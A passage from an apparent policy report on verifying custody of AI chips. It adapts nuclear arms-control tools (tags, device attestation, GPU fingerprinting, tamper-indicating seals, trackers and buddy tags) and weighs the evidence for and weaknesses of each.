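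The main inconvenience of reflective particle tags is the reader. Smartt, Sinclair and colleagues (2014), in *Non-Contact Handheld Reader for Reflective Particle Tags*, note that the standard model has to dock with a flat frame around the tag, so it can't be used on curved surfaces or at sites whose owners forbid contact. They built a handheld version and tested it on two tags. Repeat readings of the same tag shared 8 to 36 percent of their image features, readings of different tags shared almost none, and the team arbitrarily set the passing mark at 5 percent. The "counterfeit" in this test was the other tag, so the result shows that the reader can tell two genuine tags apart, but not that it would catch a forgery.

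A particle tag could work on a chip package, but the package in a running server sits under a heat sink or cold plate. To read the tag, an inspector would have to shut the server down and remove the cooling. A tag painted somewhere more accessible would be on a part that could be separated from the chip. The method therefore suits chips in storage, chips awaiting installation and small random samples of installed ones.

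### Signatures already in the material

An inspector can identify an item without adding anything to it by recording a feature it already has. Metal has a fine internal grain that differs from piece to piece, and ultrasound can image it. *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Unique Item Identification* (Good, Tanner and colleagues, 2016) describes placing a probe at a chosen spot, sending in an ultrasonic wave, and making an image from the echoes that scatter back. That image becomes the reference for later visits.

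*Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament* (Good, Simpkins and colleagues, 2003) describes a test of this method at the Pantex plant on five B61 trainers, which are realistic bombs with no explosives or nuclear material. The team recorded two reference images from each. Plant staff then chose a trainer, covered its label and moved it out of sight of the others. The software compared one new scan with all ten references, matched the two from the correct trainer and rejected the other eight.

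The report counts this as ten correct decisions out of ten, but all ten concern a single trainer, which someone guessing would have identified one time in five. In a looser trial the day before, the software missed two of four true matches, and the team could not explain why. The probe had to return to within half a millimeter of its first position, which required a fixture clamped against the bomb's lifting lugs. The probe also needed a wet gel that safety reviewers had not approved for real weapons.

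Acoustic resonance works on a whole container. Any object vibrates most strongly at particular frequencies that depend on its shape, material and contents, and inspectors can shake a drum to record them. According to *Acoustic Resonance Spectroscopy Intrinsic Seals* (1994), taking the lid off and putting it back shifts some of the frequencies, because nobody can exactly recreate the stresses between lid and drum. Olinger, Lyon and colleagues call this an "intrinsic seal" in *Acoustic Resonance Spectroscopy in Nuclear Safeguards*, but they had tried it only in simulated storage and said a final evaluation would need field tests.

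*Supporting Technology for Chain of Custody of Nuclear Weapons and Materials* reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory used low-frequency electromagnetic measurements to get a yes-or-no answer on whether a sealed metal container held specific components. This test reveals a substitution only if the fake is a different kind of object. Sandia National Laboratories has worked on a magnetic identifier distinctive to each container. It needs no battery, and technicians can attach it to the outside of the container or build it into the wall.

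Some signatures can identify a kind of object but not an individual one. Marleau, Johnson and colleagues (2024), in *Non-nuclear Component Signatures for Warhead Dismantlement Confirmation*, show that neutrons from a warhead's core make nearby steel parts slightly radioactive. The ratio between two of the resulting isotopes depends on the steel's composition, the length of the exposure and the time since it ended, but not on the strength of the neutron source, which cancels out. An inspector could therefore show that a scrap bracket had spent years inside a warhead, but couldn't tell which one.

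### Numbers on the package and in the silicon

A printed serial number is readable without power or special equipment, but anyone with a label printer or an engraving laser can copy it. The numbers are still somewhat useful when inspectors have a complete list of them, because if two chips share a number, at least one is a fake. A cheater can avoid detection by making sure inspectors never see both chips.

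Manufacturers can also write a number into the die during testing by permanently changing tiny links in the circuit, known as fuses. Nobody can rub this number off or transfer it to another die. But inspectors read it through software on the host's machine, and the number isn't secret, so a host who has read it once can alter the software to report it for a different chip. A fused number therefore meets the third requirement but fails the first two.

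### Secret keys and signed replies

A tag is much harder to copy if it holds a secret. Fetter and Garwin described an early example, an electronic tag that stored a long list of secret numbers. At each reading, the tag would report its serial number, a count of past readings and the next secret number, then erase that number. The inspector would check the number against a master list. The host could not counterfeit the tag by recording the exchange, because each number was valid only once.

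Modern device keys do the same job without the list. At the factory, each chip gets a private key that stays inside it and a matching public key that anyone may see. The manufacturer issues a signed certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine chip. To check the chip later, an inspector sends it a random number, which the chip signs with its private key. The inspector then checks the signature against the public key and the certificate against the manufacturer's key. The industry calls this attestation.

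*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) says that current methods of identifying a chip remotely rely on keys of this kind in Nvidia's Confidential Compute system. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of processor Nvidia makes. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips have stronger attestation than the earlier Hopper and Ampere generations. Hopper includes the H100 and H200, which smugglers have allegedly tried to move into restricted markets.

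Other chipmakers already use factory keys to prove origin. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an Infineon executive says the company considered programming and testing its chips in isolated secure rooms. That would have raised the price of a microcontroller from $2 to $5, so Infineon instead inserts a key at the factory, which lets the buyer check where a chip came from without a paper trail. Price is a weaker objection for AI chips, because even if secure rooms added a hundred times as much per chip, the extra $300 would be a small fraction of a module's price.

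Keys have three weaknesses as custody tools, and the most immediate is that replies can be relayed. The host controls the server and its network, so it can forward the inspector's random number to the real chip in another building and return a valid signature. Fetter and Garwin anticipated this and suggested including coded location and time information in the reply. Timing the reply, as signal-based location checks do, limits how far away the real chip can be. An inspector on site can do better by unplugging the server from the network and querying it through a direct cable.

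A host might also extract the key. Nvidia didn't design Confidential Compute to resist advanced attacks by someone holding the chip, and Tee and Happel name focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes as tools that could extract the key. They don't report anyone extracting one from an Nvidia AI chip. A host that succeeded could put the key in a decoy, leave the decoy in the rack, and move the real chip away. Since every chip has its own key, the host would have to repeat the extraction for each chip it wanted to divert, without breaking the chip.

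Tolk advised asking how much an adversary would pay to duplicate each tag, which he put as high as several million dollars for some systems. A smuggler has no reason to spend more on extracting a key than the chip is worth to its buyer, but a state that badly wanted hidden computing power might spend more.

The third weakness is that every chip's certificate is signed with the manufacturer's key, so a dishonest or hacked manufacturer could certify any number of undeclared chips. This matters little when the United States checks Nvidia chips that it allowed abroad, but it would be a serious problem in a treaty between the United States and China, because each side would have to trust certificates issued by companies in the other's jurisdiction. Inspectors could reduce the problem by recording every chip's public key at the factory and rejecting any chip not on their list, but they would still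 have to make sure that the factory kept no copies of the private keys.

### Fingerprints from manufacturing variation

No two dies are exactly alike, even from the same production line. A physically unclonable function is a circuit that turns these accidental differences into a response. *Physically Unclonable Functions for Secure IoT Authentication and Hardware-Anchored AI Model Integrity* (2026) explains that the device generates the response on demand by measuring its own physical properties. The device therefore has no permanently stored secret for a thief to extract.

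Tee and Happel looked for something similar in chips that Nvidia had already sold, using only software. An H200 contains many processing blocks that work in parallel. Their program makes the blocks race to add one to a shared counter and records the order in which they do so. Small hardware differences change that order from chip to chip. The inspector supplies a starting number, called a seed, that determines which thread in each block takes part and how long it waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. The inspector records fingerprints for many seeds before the chip is sold, then later sends one of those seeds that hasn't yet been used in a check and compares the reply with the recorded fingerprint.

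They rented 24 H200s through a cloud service and ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and the other two as later checks. A single check identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval, 97.3 to 99.5 percent). Taking the better match of two checks raised accuracy to 100 percent (98.5 to 100 percent).

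These are good results for software on unmodified chips, but they are far from meeting the sixth requirement. At a site with 10,000 chips, an error rate of 1.2 percent would mean about 120 misidentified chips on a single pass. Running every check twice produced no errors in the experiment, but the confidence interval is consistent with up to 150 errors at such a site.

The test was also easier than an inspector's task. The procedure always chose the closest of 24 registered chips, so it would have named one of them even for an unregistered chip. In practice, a host would claim that a chip is number 1197, and the inspector would have to accept or reject that claim. The inspector would need a cutoff for how much two fingerprints may differ, but the team reports that runs on the same chip occasionally differed a lot.

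Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which creates two further problems. First, registration is slow. An inspector can use each seed only once, because the host could replay its old reply to a repeated seed. Registering enough seeds for a year of daily checks, at eight runs per seed, would take almost two and a half hours per chip. Second, a host could use a faster run to hide how far away the chip is. Finishing the program 1 percent early would gain 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to cover roughly 2,900 kilometers of fiber and back.

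Tee and Happel say they haven't shown the fingerprint to be stable over a chip's lifetime, after transport or across temperatures. They also haven't ruled out that an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to predict its responses. They suggest keeping many different fingerprinting programs, some of them unseen, so that breaking one would not be enough. Nvidia's knowledge of how its chips work inside would help test these programs properly, but a manufacturer that sided with the host could use the same kind of knowledge to break them.

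*Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) supports the basic idea with an even smaller sample. It measured how long each processing block takes to reach shared memory on two L40 chips. Their averages were almost identical, at 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the block-by-block maps differed by far more than the measurement noise, and a classifier told the chips apart every time. Part of the difference comes from the blocks that the manufacturer disabled, since each L40 uses 142 of its 144. The two chips also ran different driver software, and a sample of two can't show how often a third chip would resemble one of them.

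*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that a similar map barely changed under heavy load. But it compared two different products, so it couldn't show that the method can distinguish chips of the same model. Rounding errors, the fingerprint used in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), reveal a GPU's model but not the individual unit, much as neutron activation reveals that a bracket came from a warhead but not which one.

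### How the identifiers compare

The table scores four chip identifiers against Fetter and Garwin's requirements, with a particle tag on the package for comparison. The scores are rough judgments from the evidence above. The last two rows cover whether each method needs power and whether it requires trusting the manufacturer.

| Requirement | Printed serial number | Fused number | Device key | Silicon fingerprint | Particle tag |
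|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Resists copying | No | No | Yes against companies, doubtful against states | Promising, not yet attacked | Yes |
| 2. Resists faked readings | No | No | Partly, relaying is possible | Partly, relaying is possible | Yes, if an inspector reads it |
| 3. Can't be moved | No | Yes | Yes, unless extracted | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Hides live location | Yes | Yes | Not with remote checks | Not with remote checks | Yes |
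| 5. Reveals only what is needed | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the reply covers identity alone | Host must vet the program | Yes |
| 6. Few false alarms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet | Yes, with precise alignment |
| 7. Leaves the item undisturbed | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 3 seconds a run | No, cooling must come off |
| 8. Survives all conditions | Mostly | While the chip works | While the chip works | Unknown | Yes on other equipment |
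| 9. Cheap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tag yes, labor no |
| Works without power | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Works without trusting the manufacturer | No | No | No | If inspectors register the chip | If inspectors apply the tag |

Device keys are the best choice for a chip that is running, and particle tags are the best choice for one that isn't. A treaty between states that distrust each other's manufacturers would need the tag, the fingerprint or both in addition to the key. Fingerprints aren't ready for that role, since the evidence for them comes from 24 chips.

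### What links the die to the server

The fused number, the key and the silicon fingerprint all belong to the processor die. Since nobody can practically separate the processor from its memory, the die's identity can stand for the whole package. But a well-equipped repair shop can unsolder the package from its module, and modules are even easier to swap between servers. A serial number on a module or server therefore doesn't identify the chips inside it.

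To link these layers, inspectors would need a record of each server's number, its modules and the public key of every die. They could check the record by querying all the chips in a server together and comparing the replies with it. A swapped module would then show up as one missing key and one new key, and the host would have to account for both. Benz, Tanner and Duckworth (2013) similarly argue that a seal on a warhead container stands in for the item inside, but a signature of the item and container together gives a stronger link.

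In Semiconductor Engineering's report, Mark Tehranipoor of the University of Florida describes a technique in which systems regularly signal one another, so that removing one from the group is noticeable. The signals show that the machines are together but not where they are, so a host that moved the whole group would go unnoticed.

A chip that no longer powers on can't sign a random number or run a fingerprinting program. A host could therefore report a working chip as failed, hand over a dead one with a forged serial number and keep the original. If inspectors had painted a particle tag on each package at the factory and stored an image of the tag with the die's public key, they could check a dead chip against the same record as a working one.

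## Can sealed containers protect chips in shipment and storage?

A chip travels from the factory to the data center switched off in a box, and it may then wait in a warehouse. Device keys and silicon fingerprints are no use during that time, so inspectors have to rely on the box.

### What a seal preserves

The procedure is the same for a drum of plutonium and a crate of servers. The inspector confirms what is in the container and watches staff close it. The inspector then threads a wire or an optical fiber through the lid's fastening, so that nobody can lift the lid without breaking the loop, and locks the ends of the loop into the seal. Last, the inspector makes a record that includes the seal's number and an image of a feature that is hard to reproduce. On the next visit, the inspector compares the seal with the record. If they match and the loop is whole, the earlier check of the contents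 is still valid.

A seal can't correct a mistake made before the crate was closed. If the inspector missed a dummy server inside, even a perfect seal would only guarantee that the dummy was still there.

### Seals in use

Civil nuclear inspectors have far more experience with seals than anyone in arms control. Since the 1960s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has used a copper and brass cap that snaps shut over the ends of a wire loop. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment*, the inside of each cap carries random scratches and smears of solder, which staff photograph before use. Inspectors later remove the seal and send it to Vienna, where staff compare it with the photographs. They typically check 20,000 seals a year this way. Waiting for this check would be awkward for a shipment of servers, because the buyer wants to unpack them on the day they arrive.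 The agency has since developed a replacement that inspectors can check on site with a handheld device.

The Cobra seal replaces the wire with a bundle of plastic optical fibers. When the inspector closes the seal, a blade cuts into the bundle and blocks some of the strands at random. Light shone into the loop then produces a pattern of bright and dark fiber ends that is unique to that seal. The inspector photographs the pattern at once and checks it against the photograph on later visits, without removing the seal. Newer versions also have reflective particles molded into the body, which work on the same principle as Sandia's missile tag.

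Electronic seals suit containers that the host has legitimate reasons to open. The IAEA's current model, which NuDiVe also used, sends a pulse of light around its fiber loop about eight times a second and logs how long each opening lasts. The IAEA knows of no way to splice the fiber between pulses. If anyone opens the seal's housing, the seal erases the secret keys it uses to authenticate its data, so repairing the housing can't hide the intrusion. The main batteries last two years. The loop can be more than a kilometer long, and inspectors can read the seal remotely.

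The table compares the main kinds of seal. The annual figures come from Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), and the figure for electronic seals refers to the older model that the IAEA has been replacing.

| Seal | Evidence of opening | How inspectors check it | Main limitation | IAEA use per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cap on a wire loop | Cut wire, or scratches that don't match | In Vienna, after removal | Slow result, single use | 18,000 |
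| Adhesive tape | Visible damage | By eye | Good for 24 hours or less | 12,000 |
| Cobra fiber loop | Changed light pattern | By photograph, on site | Takes longer to install, costs more | 1,200 |
| Electronic fiber loop | Entry in the seal's log | With a reader or remotely | Needs a battery | 1,500 |

### Why the walls matter

A seal can reveal tampering only at the opening it closes. Someone who cuts through the side of a crate leaves the seal intact, so the IAEA requires inspectors to examine the container, the wire and the seal together. Sandia's overview calls containment "as important as the seal that closes it" and says the subject still gets too little attention. It also notes that the containers usually belong to the facility and inspectors can't redesign them.

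*Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey* (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015) reviews ways to make a container's walls reveal damage. Inspectors can check a metal container with an eddy-current probe, which detects changes in the metal's electrical and magnetic properties caused by cutting, drilling or welding. The host doesn't have to modify the container. Inspectors can also wrap an item in several layers of printed film, shrink the film with heat and photograph the resulting pattern. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has designed a conductive fabric that would cover a whole container and change in electrical resistance if someone pierced it.

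Each method has drawbacks in a busy building. Ordinary handling scratches coatings, the conductive fabric needs power, and inspectors often can't see the back or underside of a large container. Shrink wrap is cheap and quick to apply but not very durable. Particle coatings work on a small seal, but Smartt and Gastelum don't consider them feasible for a wall or even a large cabinet panel.

Cardboard and foam on a wooden pallet would fail any of these checks, so a treaty would need to require sturdier packaging for servers, such as a reusable metal case. That seems affordable. If a pallet holds four eight-chip servers and each chip sells for $30,000, the chips alone are worth $960,000, so a $10,000 case would add about 1 percent to that even if the shipper used it only once.

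### How well seals resist attack

The best published evidence on seals is discouraging. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory spent years trying to open seals and close them again without leaving signs of tampering. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* reports the first round, in which the team found quick, low-tech ways to defeat all 79 designs it tested. These seals needed no power, and some were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and weapons control.

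In *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (2002), Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco extended the work to 198 more seals, some of them electronic. They demonstrated 289 attacks and again defeated every seal. By 2006 the team had studied 244 designs, about 19 percent of which had some role in nuclear safeguards. *Cargo Security Issues* (2006), a set of slides from the team, gives a median attack time of 43 seconds and a median cost of $5 for tools and supplies.

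More expensive seals took only slightly longer to defeat. Across 393 attacks, the correlation between price and defeat time was 0.10, so price explained about 1 percent of the variation. On the fitted line, a seal that cost $100 more took about 27 seconds longer to defeat. A seal's level of technology predicted defeat time only slightly better, with a correlation of 0.19.

These results don't show that seals are useless. The attackers were specialists, and they didn't have to reach a guarded container unseen. The published results are totals, so they don't show how the IAEA's own seals performed. The agency has an independent body assess every seal system it authorizes so that it can address the weaknesses. Johnston and colleagues concluded that simple changes to a seal, or to how people use it, would often improve it dramatically, but that users almost never made them. They also called for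 better training, which matters for freight because a tired warehouse worker may be the only person who looks at the seal.

Still, relying on a single seal would be unwise for cargo worth a million dollars. Where nuclear material is hard to reach, the IAEA often covers a credible diversion route with two devices that don't share a weakness, such as two different types of seal, or a seal and a camera. Adding a second kind of seal to a pallet of servers should protect it better than using a more expensive version of the first.

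The Los Alamos team also proposed "anti-evidence" seals, which start with information that only an untouched seal would have and erase it when someone opens the container. An ordinary seal has to keep a trace of tampering until someone inspects it, which gives the attacker time to repair or replace the seal. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) describes four anti-evidence devices, including one for truck cargo. The claim that they avoid the basic weaknesses of ordinary seals comes from the inventors. The IAEA's electronic seal works similarly by erasing its keys.

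### Equipment that both sides can trust

In arms control, neither side can assume that the seal itself is trustworthy. The inspector needs to confirm that the equipment is genuine and its data are true, a process called authentication. The host needs to confirm that the equipment is safe and collects only what the parties agreed to, which is called certification.

In the warhead case, protecting the host's secrets makes it harder for the inspector to trust the result, and vice versa. *Technologies and Procedures to Verify Warhead Status and Dismantlement* (Garwin, 2001) discusses instruments that show a red or green light, like the one in the UK–Norway exercise. The instrument always stays with the host because its measurements could reveal secrets. But the inspector then has to worry that the light turns green whatever is in the container, or that the host has altered the stored data the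 instrument compares the warhead to. Garwin proposes that the two sides prepare a system together that both fully understand, perhaps choosing it from several candidates. The inspector also keeps a short digital fingerprint of the stored data, which would no longer match if the host changed anything.

Once the two sides have agreed on a design, random selection helps each check the other's equipment. Suppose the inspectors bring 50 electronic seals and the host picks ten at random to take apart. If five of the 50 contain a hidden transmitter that dismantling would reveal, the host has a 69 percent chance of finding at least one. If only one does, the chance falls to 20 percent. But if the host also chooses which seal goes on which container, the inspectors can't make sure a doctored one ends up where they want to spy. The inspectors can do the same with equipment the host supplies. Neither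 side can find a flaw this way if every unit has it and dismantling doesn't reveal it.

Chips in transit should be an easier case than warheads. A copper cap has no electronics, so it can't be used to spy, and an electronic seal on a crate records little except when the crate was open. A host might want to protect the number of chips, their buyer and their destination, but an export regulator already knows most of that. Data centers are more sensitive. According to Sandia's overview, plant operators may fear that remote access to monitoring equipment will open a way into their other systems, and a cloud company would probably have the same fear. Inspectors could avoid this problem by using seals they read by hand.

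A seal also adds nothing to the chip itself. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over the risk of "backdoors" in its chips, which the company strongly denied having. A customer with that worry might accept a seal on the packaging, since it comes off before the servers are connected to a network.

### Trackers hidden in server shipments

US authorities have already placed location trackers in some shipments of AI servers, though not as part of an agreed custody scheme. *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, an August 2025 Reuters investigation carried by The Citizen, cites two people with direct knowledge who said officials hid trackers in selected shipments under investigation. Five people in the server trade knew of trackers in shipments from manufacturers such as Dell and Super Micro. In one 2024 case, a shipment of Dell servers had large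 trackers on the boxes and smaller ones in the packaging and inside the servers. Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (2025) describes the largest as about the size of a smartphone.

The sources were anonymous, and Reuters couldn't establish how often officials used the devices. Dell said it was not aware of any such government initiative. The method dates back to at least 1985, when customs officers with a search warrant put a tracker in a crate of Hughes Aircraft equipment at a Houston airport.

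Smugglers know about the trackers. Two resellers in China told Reuters that they routinely searched diverted servers for them. In an American criminal case, an affidavit quotes a message telling one defendant to look carefully for a tracker on servers containing Nvidia's H200 chips. When a tracker stops reporting, investigators can't easily tell whether a smuggler removed it, its battery died, or its signal is weak.

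Trackers and seals address different kinds of cheating. A seal is useful only if someone later inspects it, so it can help reveal whether part of a delivered pallet's contents was replaced, but it doesn't help if a smuggler steals the whole pallet. Officials would learn of that theft from a tracker or from an inspector waiting at the destination. A secret tracker is unsuitable for a treaty because the host can't certify a device it doesn't know about, but two states could agree on one attached visibly to the outside of the case.

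### A pallet from the integrator to the data center

Suppose a server integrator, a company that assembles chips into finished machines, is shipping four eight-chip servers abroad. An inspector switches on the servers, checks the keys of all 32 chips and watches staff pack the machines into a metal case. A Cobra seal and an electronic seal close the case, and the inspector photographs the seals and every surface. At the data center, another inspector compares the seals and surfaces with the record, opens the case and checks the keys again. This procedure applies the nuclear method to chips, and nobody has published a trial of it.

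| Check | What a good result establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Keys at the integrator | 32 chips on the registry were in these servers | Whether the integrator built servers it didn't declare |
| Watching the packing | The servers that the inspector checked went into the case | Anything that happened while the inspector looked away |
| Open tracker | The case followed the declared route | Whether the servers were still in it |
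| Seals on arrival | Nobody opened the lid on the way | Skilled defeat of both seals, or entry through the walls |
| Surfaces on arrival, including the underside | Nobody cut into the case | A repair too good for the method to find |
| Keys after unpacking | The same 32 chips arrived | Whether anyone tampered with them, and where they go next |

The last check makes this case very different from a warhead's. If customs officers cut both seals to look inside, custody lapses, but the inspector can still switch on the servers and confirm that all 32 chips are there. The NuDiVe inspectors could not do a similar check after the separated material went into an unsearched room.

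When inspectors check keys at both ends, seals add fairly little against an ordinary reseller but matter more against a state. A state that wanted to extract a chip's key and put it in a decoy would need time alone with the chip, and intact seals make it much less likely that anyone had that time. Seals would also help when a chip worked when staff packed it but arrives dead, leaving inspectors no key to check. The electronic seal's log would show when someone opened the case, which narrows down who had it then.

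Inspectors couldn't be present for every pallet. A million chips, packed 32 to a pallet, would fill 31,250 pallets. Putting one seal on each would take about as many passive seals as the IAEA used in a year around 2006, which was roughly 30,000. According to Semiconductor Engineering, chip companies used to send employees to watch a production run, follow the chips to their destination and account for every sealed crate, which was expensive and open to abuse.

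Sweden faces a similar problem with spent nuclear fuel. Its planned repository will receive casks about once a day for decades, and each needs a seal before it leaves the packaging plant and a check when it arrives. *Developing reliable safeguards seals for application verification and removal by State operators* (2017) therefore looks at letting the operators do this work. The IAEA already lets operators attach its electronic seal if an inspector verifies it before anyone takes it off. For chips, the integrator's staff could attach the seals and inspectors could check them when the pallets arrive. But an inspector who wasn't there for the packing would have to trust the integrator about what went into the case.

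### Racks and warehouses

A large rack can be shipped as a single sealed item, but it is harder to seal once it is running, because air, cables and cooling pipes have to pass through the enclosure. Those gaps may be tolerable, because a thief would need one big enough to fit a module through. Repairs are a bigger problem. Each repair would break a single-use seal, but an electronic seal would log the opening, and inspectors could compare the log with the operator's repair records. They could then check keys only in the opened racks. The IAEA can connect up to 32 of its electronic seals in a chain and read them all through one connection, which would cover 2,304 processors if each seal secured a rack of 72.

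Inspectors have no easy alternative to seals and cameras for monitoring a warehouse of unpowered chips. A distributor's warehouse would need a seal on every pallet because pallets come and go all day. A storage site for chips that a treaty required to stay switched off would be simpler to monitor, since few people would have a reason to enter. Inspectors could seal the doors and rely on cameras, which the IAEA finds most effective in storage areas with little activity.

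The agency sets its cameras to take at least two pictures in the time needed to remove an item, so that reviewers can see which way it went. If a forklift needs a minute to take a pallet out of view, one picture every 20 seconds would be enough. A power cut that put out the lights would make the record inconclusive, so the agency has developed battery-powered lamps.

A long-term store also has to guard against crates that are correctly labeled but have nothing useful inside. For missiles in canisters, DeLand and colleagues cite Fetter and Garwin's warning that tags on containers need seals as well, or the host can use dummies and empty canisters to hide excess weapons. Inspectors should therefore open a few crates of their own choosing on each visit, switch on the servers, check the keys and reseal the crates. They should also replace the other seals from time to time, so that an attacker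 doesn't have years to study them.

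## Can holdings be checked without tagging each chip?

Seals and keys let inspectors follow particular chips. A treaty that capped how many AI chips each state may own would also require inspectors to check a total, and they couldn't visit every building at once. Fetter and Garwin give an example with missiles. Inspectors who find 30 at one site in January, 40 at another in June and 50 at a third in December can't tell whether the state owns 120 missiles or 50 that it moves between sites. Visiting every site on the same day would prevent double counting, but it would take many inspectors and would show a rival where all the missiles were.

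### A ban on untagged items

Fetter and Garwin propose making exactly as many tags as the treaty allows weapons and attaching one to each weapon. This turns the numerical limit into a ban on untagged weapons. Finding a single untagged weapon anywhere proves a violation, so inspectors never have to work out the total. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton engineer who later worked on the idea, compares the tags to license plates in Princeton University's *Princeton's small commuter line* (2020). Authorities count the plates they have issued instead of gathering all the cars in one parking lot, and they stop any car without a plate.

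The host has little reason to keep tags in reserve, because each unused tag leaves another weapon untagged. Tags can't reveal a hidden stockpile, but they make it risky to store or repair hidden weapons alongside legal ones.

The treaty also has to define clearly what needs a tag. Fetter and Garwin give the example of a limit on soldiers, under which an armed man without the right card might turn out to be a police officer. A chip treaty would have the same problem near its performance threshold, where inspectors would need to tell a processor that needs a tag from a slightly slower one that doesn't.

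Fetter and Garwin doubted that inspectors would often find an untagged weapon, because the host controls access to the site. A cheating host would delay or refuse the inspection, so the evidence would usually be the refusal. They also saw a risk that, once a treaty relied on tags, other countries would accept only an untagged weapon as proof of cheating.

### The buddy tag

Attaching tags to nuclear missiles is awkward. Many missiles sit in silos or climate-controlled canisters, and the host may fear that a tag will interfere with the weapon or help an enemy target it. An inspector who kept seeing the same missile at a repair depot might also learn how reliable it was. In 1991 Sandia published a way around these problems, which Jordan describes in *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem*. A buddy tag stays near a weapon instead of on it and needn't be assigned to a particular one.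 Inspectors must be able to confirm that the tag was already at the site when they announced their visit.

The announcement starts a stand-down, during which the host may not move weapons or tags. On arrival, the inspectors check that there is a tag for every weapon, that the tags are genuine and untampered with, and that none has moved since the announcement. Without the last check, a host with too many weapons could bring in spare tags from elsewhere. Since only the count matters, the tags could stay together in a shielded storeroom.

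The motion sensor has to detect a slow, careful theft but ignore passing traffic. Sandia's version used three accelerometers and software that estimated displacement from their readings, filtering out very slow changes, such as temperature drift, and fast vibrations. Jordan reports that it could detect an acceleration of 10 millionths of gravity, and that this signal was clearly distinguishable from the noise of a truck loaded to 60,000 pounds crossing a speed bump four feet away or a locomotive passing 12 feet away at 45 miles per hour.

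This sensitivity matters because the host has many hours to move a tag. On a perfectly smooth path, a cart whose acceleration never exceeded 10 millionths of gravity could carry a tag 10 kilometers in under six hours. No real road is that smooth, and Jordan thought even a state couldn't move a tag so gently.

Sandia apparently never completed a full prototype of the tag. Glaser told Princeton University that some of the electronics were under strict export controls and that a briefcase-sized portable computer stood in for the tag.

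### The 2017 version for warheads

DeLand and colleagues, a joint Sandia and Princeton team, revived the idea for warheads with $150,000 in project funding. They divide the life of a buddy tag into four phases:

1. **Start-up.** Each side gives the other one tag for every item it has declared, and the host distributes the tags among its sites.
2. **Normal operations.** The host moves warheads as it needs to, and a tag travels with each warhead that goes to another site.
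3. **Inspection.** The inspectors choose a site at short notice and compare the number of tags with the number of warheads.
4. **Destruction.** When the host reduces its stockpile, the two sides destroy the surplus tags together, or the host returns them.

In the version the team favored, tags stay switched off between inspections. When the inspectors announce a visit, the host has to set the tags out and switch them on before a deadline. The deadline must be shorter than the drive from any other site, so that the host can't fetch extra tags in time. A yellow light means a tag has detected no movement but hasn't run for the required period, which might be 24 or 48 hours. After that period the light turns green, or red if the tag has moved. The inspectors check each tag's identifier and seals, then count the warheads by eye without touching them. They should also be able to enter other rooms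 large enough to hide a warhead.

*A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) gives numbers for two scenarios that illustrate the concept. In one, a state declares 50 warheads at two sites but has 60. If it keeps 30 warheads and 25 tags at each site, inspectors will find five more warheads than tags at whichever site they choose, and bringing over five tags from the other site would turn those tags' lights red. The state could instead put 30 tags at one site and 20 at the other and hope that the inspectors choose the first.

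In the other scenario, the state is honest, but inspectors find warheads at a site they didn't know about, perhaps one used for maintenance. This would normally look like cheating, but because each warhead has a tag nearby, the inspectors can accept them as part of the declared 50.

### What the prototype could do

The team required an alarm if a tag moved more than 1 meter and no alarm if it moved less than 0.75 meters. It calls these distances arbitrary development targets. The technical reviewers, including Jordan, suggested going back to a limit on acceleration. They also warned that a host might hide movement by moving a tag a little, rotating it and moving it again, because the measured movements would cancel out unless the sensor also tracked rotation.

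Another suggestion was a satellite navigation receiver costing less than $20. Accuracy of a few meters would be enough, since a tag brought from another site would have traveled kilometers. But reception would be poor inside a bunker or a data hall, and a host who controlled the building could transmit false signals.

The prototype used the STIM300, a motion sensor with three accelerometers, three gyroscopes and three inclinometers. It can detect changes of about 2 millionths of gravity, and it is free of the American arms export controls that had complicated the earlier work. Glaser and colleagues put its price at $8,600. With a small computer and six lithium-ion cells, the tag ran for just over 24 hours, against a design goal of ten years. Switching tags on only for inspections would close most of that gap, but the battery still wouldn't last through a 48-hour notice period. The team proposed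 wireless charging or solar cells in the case.

The enclosure was a two-part welded aluminum box with a small window over the lights and holes for seals such as the Cobra. Inspectors can check the metal with an eddy-current probe. The reviewers thought stainless steel with fewer welds might be better and pointed to other designs that keep the batteries outside the protected space. The box cost about as much as the sensor. The team had not yet established how often the tag gave false alarms or missed real movements, and left vulnerability testing for later.

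Glaser and Moritz Kütt later built a $200 tag from five accelerometers in an aluminum cube on a steel plate. They tested it beside a commuter railway because two train cars weigh about as much as a missile launcher. Princeton University reports that the tag did not react to the passing train and could detect a slight push even while everything was shaking. This is good evidence that the tag avoids false alarms, but nobody outside the project appears to have published an attempt to defeat it.

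### Fakes, open gates and plain declarations

The most common criticism of buddy tags is that they can't distinguish a warhead from a mock-up. A host could put a dummy beside each tag and hide the real weapons, and Glaser and colleagues concede that the basic tag wouldn't detect this. DeLand and colleagues answer that the host would need a separate covert system to look after the hidden warheads, and that inspectors who found an untagged warhead would have proof of a violation. Inspectors could also seal the containers or measure radiation from a random sample. These measures would work, but they would bring back some of the intrusion that buddy tags were meant to avoid.

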